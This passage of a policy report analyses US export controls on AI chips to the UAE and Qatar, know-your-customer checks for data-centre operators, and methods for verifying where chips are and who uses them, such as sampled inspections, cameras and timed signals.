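Moving the UAE to A:5 could have unintentionally let any buyer there, apart from restricted-country companies, import advanced chips without a licence. At the time, BIS was enforcing its licence requirement for these chips only in certain D groups, and it exempted any country that was also in A:5. BIS prevented this by naming the UAE as a country where the requirement still applies. An exporter can ship there without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities, called Supplement No. 8 to part 740. A Dubai trading company that is not on the list needs a licence, as it did before July. BIS announced no change to the list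 in its summary of the November rule.

#### Who is on the list

UAE government agencies and the armed forces can receive chips without a licence. This approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. The Ministry of Defence could therefore import a shipment of B200s without a licence, while the state oil company ADNOC would need a licence or its own place on the list.

Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are approved: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Like the government agencies, they can use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many other controlled goods. BIS gave thermal imaging cameras as an example of the security equipment that data centres could import this way.

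G42 and Core42 are approved for chips only, which affects their investments as well as their purchases, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Some foreign investors in sensitive American technology companies must notify a US government committee before a deal. Eligibility for Strategic Trade Authorization can remove that duty in some cases, so the UAE government may benefit, but G42 and Core42 do not.

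The list neither limits how many chips anyone can receive nor identifies particular data centres. BIS left the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank, whereas its validated end user programme lists each approved data centre by name and location. An inspector would have to ask the companies or their suppliers where the chips had gone.

An approved company can probably rent its chips to customers that are not on the list. The EAR defines an end user as someone abroad who receives and uses an item. A bank that logs in to a G42 server receives no chip, so it should not need approval. If such customers needed approval, the list would be of little use to G42 or Microsoft, which both sell computing to other companies.

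#### Joining the list, and G42's deadline

Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days. The decision is based on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so. BIS must tell the applicant within five days of the decision.

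Getting on the UAE list is likely to be quicker than becoming a validated end user, partly because the Defense and Energy Departments have no formal role in deciding who is on it. But a month is little time to trace the owners of a new cloud company and its main customers.

The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means.

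This could mean that G42 registers a company in Delaware, which would take a few days and change almost nothing. It could also mean that G42 moves its headquarters to the United States, or that American investors buy a majority of its shares. Elsewhere in its chip rules, BIS looks at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. By that measure, a Delaware company with a parent in Abu Dhabi would still be a UAE company.

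Even a real move might not be enough, because the expiry clause in the list makes no exception for companies that have become American. BIS would presumably have to extend their approval or list them again. G42 would need to apply by early March to be sure of an answer before the deadline.

If the approval lapsed, G42 could keep the chips it already had. But it would need licences for new shipments, and anyone who wanted to transfer installed chips to it would also need a licence. The deadline gives the United States some leverage over G42. The approvals for the eight American companies and the UAE's government agencies have no expiry date.

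BIS made a weaker promise to MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded by Mubadala and G42, saying that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX in the UAE. Morgan Lewis concludes that each of these transactions still needs its own review because MGX is not on the list. An exporter that relied only on this promise to ship servers to MGX would break the law.

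#### Remote access by restricted-country companies

Approval removes only the licence requirement that depends on the destination. BIS warned in the rule that it does not override part 744 of the EAR, which sets requirements based on who uses an item and for what. Four months later, BIS added section 744.24, on remote access, to that part.

Suppose G42 has 10,000 B200s in Abu Dhabi, all imported without licences. A Chinese carmaker wants to rent 300 of them to train driving software. At 36,000 each, their combined TPP is 10.8 million, below the threshold of 12 million, so section 744.24 does not require a licence. If the carmaker wants 400, the total is 14.4 million and G42 needs a licence. A supplier that knew about the larger rental before shipping the chips would need one too, even though G42 is on the list.

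The same applies to Microsoft and Oracle in the UAE. None of them gets a larger allowance for Chinese customers than an unapproved company would. The allowance can be a tiny part of an approved company's stock of chips. In this example the threshold is 334 chips, or about 3% of the data centre, so a supplier that looked only at G42's overall business could easily miss it.

Suppliers still have to ask about customers. Without a licence application, BIS does not review a shipment before it leaves, and it relies more on suppliers such as Nvidia or Dell to notice warning signs. Morgan Lewis notes that General Prohibition 10 still applies even if the operator is approved.

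#### What the UAE gives in return

According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE "reaffirmed" its May 2025 investment promises, including matching investment in American AI infrastructure. BIS did not publish an amount, a timetable or a penalty for falling short, or say whether the UAE must match the cost of its data centres, their electrical capacity or their computing power.

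Matching investment has little to do with diversion, since the UAE could invest the full amount while smugglers took chips out of the country. It addresses a different objection to exporting chips, which is that data centres built in Abu Dhabi might otherwise have been built in Texas.

The UAE helps prevent diversion through its own trade-control system. BIS called the country a regional leader in trade controls and said that one of its export control officers is based there and works with the UAE authorities. These officials also have to watch many other kinds of controlled goods that pass through the UAE, one of the world's busiest trading hubs.

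The upgrade was also partly a reward for military help. BIS cited the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury and its support against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran. The United States may hesitate to withdraw the UAE's status over a chip violation because that would upset a military partner.

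### G42's own compliance systems

G42 calls its systems for meeting American requirements the Regulated Technology Environment and the Assurance Compute Framework. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes that some UAE companies developed such frameworks to satisfy the physical-security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion conditions of earlier US approvals. Morgan Lewis expects them to influence what the United States asks of other companies in the region.

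Each set of conditions deals with a different way of losing control of the chips. Guards and equipment records make it harder to remove a server from the building. Cybersecurity keeps out intruders who want to use the chips or steal the models on them. Neither would reveal a hidden remote user, so the anti-diversion conditions have to cover who the customers are and what they use the chips for.

G42's own framework has a weakness, because G42 earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen. Its description of its procedures is evidence of what it intends to do, but doesn't show how often the procedures catch anyone. It would be more reassuring if outsiders could test the system, for example by choosing 20 accounts at random and tracing their owners.

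The legal force of such a framework depends on whether the chips were imported under a licence. BIS can make a company's procedures a condition of a licence, so that breaching them also breaches US law. G42's November 2025 approval came with conditions. Chips that G42 imports under the July rule need no licence, so BIS cannot impose conditions on them that way. The United States may have kept the earlier requirements in force through a separate agreement with G42, but it has not published one.

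If there is no such agreement, G42 still has a reason to keep the systems running, because BIS will look at its compliance record if it applies to stay on the list after April 2027.

### The Qatar deal

Morgan Lewis expected the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf countries. It also reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule. That left countries to negotiate their own terms, and Qatar later received a quota.

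In a deal announced on 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the department now uses in place of "AI" under an executive order.

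The two-to-one split gives American companies most of the chips. The reported UAE plan of May 2025 would have favoured them by four to one. US investigators can reach an American operator more easily, but it matters whether the American company actually runs the building. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the 200,000 chips as going to data centres "owned by American companies", while the department's word is "operated". Under the department's wording, a data centre would qualify even if a Qatari fund owned it and hired an American company to run it.

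Qatar's quota also counts chips, whereas the approvals for G42 and Humain were measured in GB300s or their equivalent. If Nvidia's chips of 2028 are twice as fast as today's, Qatar could get twice as much computing from the same number. The department valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", which suggests that it does not have cheap chips in mind, because 300,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 billion. Newer models, or the servers and networking around the chips, could make up the difference.

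The deal includes know-your-customer (KYC) requirements and rules on physical and remote access, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor whether Qatar's operators follow them. It goes further than the November 2025 announcement, which mentioned security and reporting but not remote access. The Commerce Department has not published the rules, which could require an operator to identify every customer's ultimate parent company or only the company that pays the bill.

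The announcement listed nothing that Qatar gives specifically in return for the chips. The department mentioned a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States, but did not make any chip shipment conditional on a particular investment. A week before the announcement, Qatar had also joined the UAE and other countries in signing a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports.

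The department has only agreed to authorise the chips, so it can presumably release them in stages and slow the releases if an operator breaks the rules. Section 744.24 also applies in Qatar, regardless of how much of the quota remains.

### What the secrecy hides

Some of the secrecy is ordinary. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally requires the Commerce Department to keep the information in licence applications confidential, which protects details of companies' prices, customers and building plans. Publishing some security details would also help thieves. Congressional committees can ask for the information, but researchers and rival companies cannot normally see it.

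The department could still publish the general terms without revealing any of that. It has not disclosed whether G42, Humain or QAI may rent chips to Chinese companies at all. The EAR allow small rentals, but an individual deal could forbid them. A reporter who found a Chinese company using 200 B200s at QAI could not tell whether QAI had broken its agreement.

The public also doesn't know how often BIS can visit these sites, whether it can read customer records, or what happens after a serious breach. The department could cancel the remaining chip shipments, fine the operator or do nothing. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 is the only Gulf arrangement with a publicly known penalty for breaking its terms, and that penalty is known only because Smith described it to a reporter.

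## How can a data centre check who its customers are?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks began in banking, where they help keep out money launderers. A data-centre operator can usually check the company that signs the contract. Checking who owns that company is harder, and the operator learns who the customer's own customers are only if someone names them.

BIS has advised chip sellers in some detail on checking buyers, but has said much less about how data centres should check the companies that rent from them. Its documents and ordinary banking practice suggest an eight-step procedure. The operator identifies the customer, traces its owners, finds the headquarters, checks names against lists of restricted parties, asks about the intended use, limits the customer's computing, watches for changes, and refuses or reports a customer whose answers do not make sense.

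### One customer, eight steps

Suppose a Singapore company called Straitline asks a Malaysian operator in Johor for 1,000 H100s for a year, planning to resell the time to its own customers. A holding company registered in the British Virgin Islands owns all of Straitline's shares. Straitline does not mention that the people who run the holding company work in Shenzhen. If the operator knew this, it would need a US licence, because 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for companies with a Chinese parent.

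The operator first identifies the customer by asking for a registration number, a business licence, an address and the directors' passports. It also looks the company up in Singapore's public register instead of relying on copies. These checks catch a company that does not exist, or a fraudster posing as an employee of a real one, but Straitline passes because it does exist.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives sellers 11 warning signs, several of which an operator can apply to its own customers. The operator should look harder at a company that has almost no online presence, whose English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language, or whose address is that of a law office, a virtual office or a shipping firm. BIS also advises sellers to check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when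 the chip controls began.

Next the operator traces the owners. The Singapore register names the holding company, but outsiders cannot freely look up who owns a company in the British Virgin Islands, so the operator has to ask Straitline for an ownership chart and supporting documents. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises exporters to trace "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company. A nominee, who holds shares on someone else's behalf, can keep the real owner hidden if the paperwork is consistent.

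BIS expects data centres to check who owns or controls a customer, but the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered. A Singapore company with a 20% Chinese shareholder therefore deserves a closer look but may not need a licence. If a Chinese citizen personally owns a company that is actually run from Singapore, the company may have no Chinese parent company.

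The operator is most likely to make a mistake with Straitline at the third step, finding the headquarters. A certificate from the British Virgin Islands proves only where the parent is registered. To find out where the parent is run from, the operator can ask where its directors live and meet, where its senior staff work, which country taxes it and who has to approve the rental. Audited accounts and a video call with the parent's finance director would probably point to Shenzhen.

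If Straitline refuses to say where its parent is headquartered, or gives an incomplete answer, that is one of BIS's warning signs. An operator that noticed Shenzhen telephone numbers on the contract and asked nothing more would also be in a weak position. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes recent enforcement as increasingly focused on ignored warning signs.

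Fourth, the operator compares every name it has collected with the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the restricted-party lists of several departments. One of these is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and people that need a licence to receive American goods. Straitline and its parent are new and appear on none of these lists. The operator is more likely to catch them if it also searches for their addresses, because BIS treats sharing an address with a listed company as a warning sign.

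Checking customers' names against government lists misses many subsidiaries of listed companies. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Kharon, a company that sells screening data, had found that such a rule would newly cover thousands of subsidiaries, few of which appeared on any government list. BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so it is back in force unless BIS has extended the suspension.

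At the fifth step, the operator asks what the computing is for. Straitline says its customers will run customer-service chatbots for banks. The operator can judge whether that is plausible for a company with four employees and no earlier clients, and can call one of the banks. But Straitline is a reseller, so at best it can repeat what its own customers have told it. The operator will find it hard to catch a careful lie about use before any program has run.

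The sixth step is to write limits into the contract. The operator can forbid further reselling without its consent, require the name of anyone who will use more than a few dozen chips, and reserve the right to suspend the account. If Straitline were really run from Singapore, the contract could also cap use by its Chinese customers at, say, 700 H100s, just under the threshold. With a parent in Shenzhen, the cap would not help, because Straitline's whole rental would count toward the threshold.

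Seventh, the operator keeps checking the customer, because an honest customer can change owners within months. It repeats the ownership check every year and whenever the paying company changes. If a Hong Kong firm that nobody has mentioned starts paying Straitline's bills, repeating the check gives the operator a second chance to find the parent company it missed at the third step. Technical monitoring can also show whether the chips are being used as the customer said they would be.

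Finally, the operator can refuse the customer, apply for a licence or report its findings to BIS or its own government. Refusal protects the operator, but Straitline can then go to another data centre in Johor with better paperwork.

A developer in Beijing who borrowed the login of one of Straitline's customers could get through all eight steps. The operator would learn the developer's name only if that customer told Straitline and Straitline passed it on.

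### What US documents ask for

Five US documents since 2024 bear most directly on these checks. Only the November 2026 rule requires them of data centres generally.

| Document | Who checks | What they check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity proposal, January 2024 | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Identity and owners of foreign customers | None, as a proposal |
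| Warning sign 28, January 2025 | Companies renting out computing | Whether a foreign customer is training a very advanced model | Obsolete |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Chip sellers | Buyers' headquarters, owners and use, and cloud companies' users | Advice |
| Rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | Sellers and their buyers in China | Remote users, especially military ones | Condition of case-by-case review |
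| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories | Ownership or control from restricted countries | Binding |

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal was the most detailed on identity. It would have required American cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to verify who owned the account. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would not have covered the Johor operator unless it resold an American company's computing.

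The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump immediately revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, but the department still does not appear to have issued a final rule.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added warning sign 28 to the agency's general KYC guidance. It concerned companies renting out computing to help certain foreign customers train a model whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) fell into a new export category, 4E091. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed that category. BIS also amended the part of the EAR that contained the warning sign, so the sign has very probably been removed too. If it is still there, it refers to a category that no longer exists.

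BIS's May 2025 guidance covers cloud companies mostly as buyers of chips. Under it, a seller should find out whether a customer will use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them or rent them out. The seller should also ask the customer to attest that it will follow the EAR and pass the requirements on to its own customers. BIS calls it best practice for the seller to visit the data centre or send an independent auditor. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* interprets the guidance as also calling for strict screening by data-centre operators.

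One attestation BIS suggested in 2025 is now too narrow. In it, a cloud company promises not to provide chips for training AI models on behalf of companies from restricted countries. The cloud company could sign this truthfully and still rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese company that only runs models that are already trained. Under the November rule, that rental needs a licence unless the customer is running a commercial recommender system, so an operator that still uses the 2025 wording should extend it to cover every kind of use.

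BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on sales to China, sets the most specific terms. A seller that wants case-by-case review must send BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures. It must also list any intended remote users from eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. A cloud company that buys the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. These terms are meant to keep out military users and listed companies, since ordinary Chinese companies are the expected customers.

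The rule also requires an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to test samples from every shipment, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller stated. It does not require an independent body to test whether the buyer's customer checks work. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of sellers' certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

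BIS therefore asks for more written information about remote users when a data centre is in Shenzhen than it has publicly asked for when one is in Johor. A partnership could also require operators to give BIS a list of named users. An inspector who found anyone else using the chips could then establish a breach without having to prove who owns that user.

### Cost and thresholds

Operators object that such checks are slow and expensive. Tracing a chain of owners through three countries can take weeks. Official estimates do little to reassure operators, since in the January rule BIS put a licence application at 29.7 minutes, its standing figure for the form.

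For a large rental, the cost is still small. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, Straitline's contract is worth about $17.5 million a year, and a $20,000 investigation would cost about 0.1% of that. The maximum civil penalty could also rise. According to Morgan Lewis, bills pending in Congress in June 2026 would raise it from just under $375,000 per violation to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

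The objection is much stronger for small customers. A student who rents eight H100s for a weekend at the same price pays $768, and no operator would spend thousands of dollars checking that student's background. It makes more sense to check everyone's name and payment details, and run the full ownership check only on customers who rent more than perhaps 100 H100s. That is about an eighth of the legal threshold, which leaves room for a customer to grow before a mistake becomes a violation.

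Any threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. Someone who wants 1,000 chips could open 11 accounts with about 90 each. The operator can catch this by looking for accounts that share a director, an address or a source of payment, but it cannot see accounts at other companies.

### Resellers and records

An operator can rely on a reseller to check its own customers, or it can insist on knowing who they are. Relying on the reseller is cheaper and protects the reseller's business, since an operator that knows Straitline's customers could offer them a lower price directly. But it leaves the checking to a company that earns money from every sale. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, advises resellers as well as exporters to research the corporate structure and headquarters of both their customers and the end users.

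Straitline could instead give its customer list to an independent auditor, who would tell the operator how many chips were being used by companies from restricted countries, without naming the other customers. This would answer the commercial objection, but the auditor would still depend on Straitline for a complete list. Comparing the list with bank receipts and login records would make omissions easier to spot.

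Which company should keep the customer records is not always obvious. In answers to questions about the Diffusion Rule, BIS recognised that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the computer security and use the computing. Each may hold only some of the records, such as who pays to rent the chips or who logs in. A partnership agreement can require one named company, most sensibly the operator, to keep a complete set and produce it on request.

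US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. Morgan Lewis notes that the pending bills would extend the time limit for bringing export-control cases from five years to ten. A careful operator might therefore keep its customer files for ten years, although privacy laws often require companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

### What can Washington see?

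Customers have reasons to want secrecy. A drug company's rivals could learn from its chip rentals that it had started a large project, and a foreign bank may not want any government to know how much computing it buys. Operators in Asia and the Gulf may also hesitate to give their customer lists to the American government, because they compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

An operator can address much of this concern about confidentiality by sharing only what BIS needs to decide whether a rental requires a licence. That includes the customer's identity, its owners and headquarters, the number of chips and the general purpose. BIS does not need the customer's data, programs or models. Confidentiality is harder to protect if BIS suspects that a customer has lied about the purpose, because checking what a program does may mean looking at the customer's work.

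The law can stop an operator from sharing even the basic facts. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protect information about people, so they cover directors' passports and shareholders' home addresses but not a company's name or the number of chips it rents. Under the European law, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though the company may have other legal grounds for sending the data. Malaysian law generally lets a company send personal data abroad with the person's consent, so an operator there can ask for consent in the rental contract.

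Singapore's Banking Act forbids banks to disclose customer information except in cases the law allows. The Johor operator can see that Straitline's rent came from a Singapore account, but it cannot find out from the bank who put the money there. It can instead ask Straitline for bank statements and refuse the rental if it gets none.

China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and Straitline's parent could cite this as a reason to withhold its records. The operator need not decide whether the law really prevents disclosure, because a company's need for Beijing's permission to show its accounts is a strong sign that it is headquartered in China.

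An operator could also give its records to the host government, which could decide what to share with the United States. Malaysian officials, for example, can demand files under Malaysian law. They could compare files from several operators and might notice a customer that had split a large rental between those operators. But the host government may own the operator, as in parts of the Gulf, or may want the foreign investment that a strict check would drive away. It could also use the files to watch companies for its own purposes.

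One workable arrangement is for the operator to keep the full file on each customer and regularly give the host country's regulator a list of large customers, their parent companies and their chip numbers. BIS could then ask for a particular customer's file and give its reasons. This would protect most customers' privacy, but BIS would see only the files it knew to ask for.

### What a partnership adds

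A government can help most by providing access to records that a private company cannot see. Singapore requires most companies to record who ultimately controls them, and its authorities can read those records, although the public cannot. Tax and immigration files could show that Straitline's only director has never met its parent company's managers, or that those managers visit Singapore twice a year. An operator could send the regulator a name and get back a simple warning, without seeing the files.

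However, the agreement has to be with a government that can obtain the customer's records. Straitline's chips are in Malaysia, but its records are in Singapore, the British Virgin Islands and China, so an agreement between the United States and Malaysia would not give access to them. Malaysia would need Singapore's help to learn who controls Straitline, and neither country could expect China to help.

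Host governments can also give legal backing to the operator's questions. If Straitline lies on a private form, the operator can cancel the contract and perhaps sue. If Malaysian law required large customers to declare their owners and headquarters, a false answer could be a crime, and the accountant who signed it would risk more than losing a client. The law would also apply to the operator's local competitors, so an honest operator would not lose business to a careless one. The agreement could also provide the legal basis for sending personal data to Washington.

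A shared refusal list would deal with customers who are turned away by one operator and then try another. If an operator refused Straitline for hiding its parent company, it would tell the regulator, which would warn the other operators before they signed a contract. Operators could run the list themselves, but competitors that agree not to serve a customer may break competition law, and a government list lowers that risk. The list would need an appeals process, because a mistaken entry could shut a legitimate company out of every data centre in the country. It would also have to include directors, addresses and bank accounts, since the people behind Straitline could register a new company within days.

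## How can outsiders verify where the chips are and who uses them?

An auditor at a data centre has to check both that the chips are still there and who has been using them. These checks are separate because counting the chips doesn't show who is using them remotely, and the customer accounts alone might not show that 40 servers have been removed.

In their September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks the United States could introduce within about a year, and rated ten of them. Three concern the background checks that sellers and operators make on customers, and the table lists the other seven. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and do not come from tests.

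| Method | What it involves | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Tracing a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers | Low | Low |
| On-site inspection | Visiting the site and checking serial numbers | High | High |
| Fixed cameras | Watching the chips by remote video | Medium | Moderate, mostly at set-up |
| Video walkthrough | Directing staff who carry a camera through the building | Medium | Moderate |
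| Return requests | Asking the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High | Moderate |
| Timed signals | Measuring how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server | High | Low |
| Computing audits | Adding up the computing each customer received | Medium | Moderate |

Six of the seven deal with location. Only the last deals with use, which is the harder problem.

### Checking the chips on site

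An inspector needs a list of the chips that should be in a data centre, and often there isn't one. BIS can see from licence applications and export filings how many chips exporters have shipped to a site, but not how many should be there today. The EAR's general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log. Data centres in the validated end user programme must keep one and report to BIS twice a year, and a partnership could extend that duty to every operator in the host country.

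An inspector who has a list can pick serial numbers from it and ask to see those chips. Reading the labels is not enough, because they can be copied. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them at the site, examine the labels for tampering and make sure the machines work.

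An inspector can also identify a running chip using the secret cryptographic key that each recent AI chip contains. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the manufacturer's records show which chip the signature belongs to. This takes longer than reading a label, so an inspector might read many labels and request signatures from fewer chips.

### How many chips does an inspector have to check?

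Nobody can examine every chip at a large site, but a random sample can give strong evidence. Suppose a data centre should contain 35,000 chips, the number that G42 and Humain could each buy under their 2025 approvals, and that 350 of them (1%) are missing. The chance that the first chip an inspector checks is present is 0.99, and the chance that the first two are both present is about 0.99 × 0.99. The chance that *n* checks find nothing missing is about 0.99ⁿ.

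An inspector who checks 297 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 350 missing chips. If only 100 chips are missing, the inspector needs about 1,030 checks for the same chance. If only one is missing, the inspector needs 33,250.

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of chips missing, and very little on the size of the site. If a data centre ten times as large were missing 1% of its chips, 298 checks would be enough. But the same number of missing chips is harder to find at a larger site. If 350 chips were missing out of 350,000, the inspector would need almost 3,000 checks. The two governments therefore have to decide how large a loss an inspection should be able to detect.

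If it takes five minutes to find and identify a chip, 297 checks take about 25 hours and 1,030 take about 86. Inspectors could spread the work over four visits a year, with 75 checks each, and have roughly the same 95% chance of detecting missing chips over the year, provided the chips were gone before the first visit.

These figures rest on assumptions that may not hold: the list is complete, the inspector chooses chips at random, the operator does not learn the choice in advance, and no chips move during the inspection. Most importantly, the inspector must be able to reach any chip on the list and tell whether it is the right one. If a hall with 3,500 chips is off limits because a customer has rented it privately, the 95% applies only to the other 31,500, and extra checks elsewhere cannot reveal what is missing from that hall. An agreement should therefore give inspectors access to rented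 halls and make any refusal a reason to investigate further.

A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s each year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would replace about 158 a year, and some would be away for repair on any given day. The operator should be able to show inspectors the repair records.

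#### Between visits

Seals and cameras can keep an inspector's count valid for longer. After checking a rack, an inspector can put a numbered seal on its door that breaks when someone opens it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector does not have to count that rack again. Technicians will break some seals during ordinary repairs, so the operator has to log each opening and the reason.

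Fixed cameras can record what happens between visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that tampering with one is recorded by the other. Each camera would also have its own cryptographic certificate, so the auditor could confirm which device the footage came from. They found one commercial camera with most of the right features, but could not establish whether it records the time and place in its footage. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an auditor on a video call can direct an employee around the building, choose which racks to open and ask the employee to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods below a visit in person, partly because realistic fake video is now a concern.

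BIS could also issue return requests, picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that arrives on time was very probably already in the country. Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to the replacements a data centre already makes. That is true of ten or twenty requests a year, but a full sample of 297 would be almost twice the normal number of replacements at the 35,000-chip site. Return requests therefore make more sense as an occasional test than as a way to check the full sample.

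### Timing a signal

A timed signal can show roughly where a chip is without anyone entering the building. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay gives the maximum distance it can be from the server.

A signal sent to a chip can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so over an ordinary connection the limit is closer to 100 × *t* kilometres.

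Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor after 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is less informative, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be thousands of kilometres away or nearby on a congested network. An auditor can narrow down the area by using several servers in different places, since the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

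The timing method is too imprecise to identify a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Central Singapore and Johor Bahru, across the Malaysian border, are closer together than that, so the method might miss a transfer between the two countries that needed a licence. It could still show that the chip had not gone to China.

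Timed signals also work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply. A chip that stops replying may have been stolen, broken or unplugged. The most practical use of the signals may be helping inspectors choose which sites to visit, and they are cheap enough for that. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

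Their "high" rating for effectiveness still looks too high. They define it as difficult to evade even for well-funded, state-backed groups, yet they acknowledge that such a group could interfere with the measurements. They recommend registering each chip to a particular site and putting additional trusted servers near high-risk countries. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, but a prototype that works when the chip's owner cooperates is little evidence that the method would work against an owner trying to evade it.

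#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun to use a version of this idea in Fleet Intelligence, optional software it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. It uses server data as well as communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

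On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software is free and already covers more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That is a third of the number that the Qatar deal alone allows through 2028. Customers can use the software to show BIS the identity and location of their chips during an audit.

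Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to a company that refuses. According to Voltgrid News, the signed identity reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If the requirement relies on these reports, it will not cover the many H100s and H200s already in use, and inspectors will have to check those in other ways.

#### The Chip Security Act

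Congress may soon require some kind of chip tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

Despite its name, the mechanism could be an inspection rather than something in the chip. The bill's definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories", according to the text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, so the department could choose these over timed signals. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because the sampling arithmetic fails if an operator can prepare for the visit.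 But the quoted definition does not prevent the department from requiring surprise visits in its own rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has since said that Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to questions about it. Its decision to require foreign neoclouds to use location software is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least on newer chips.

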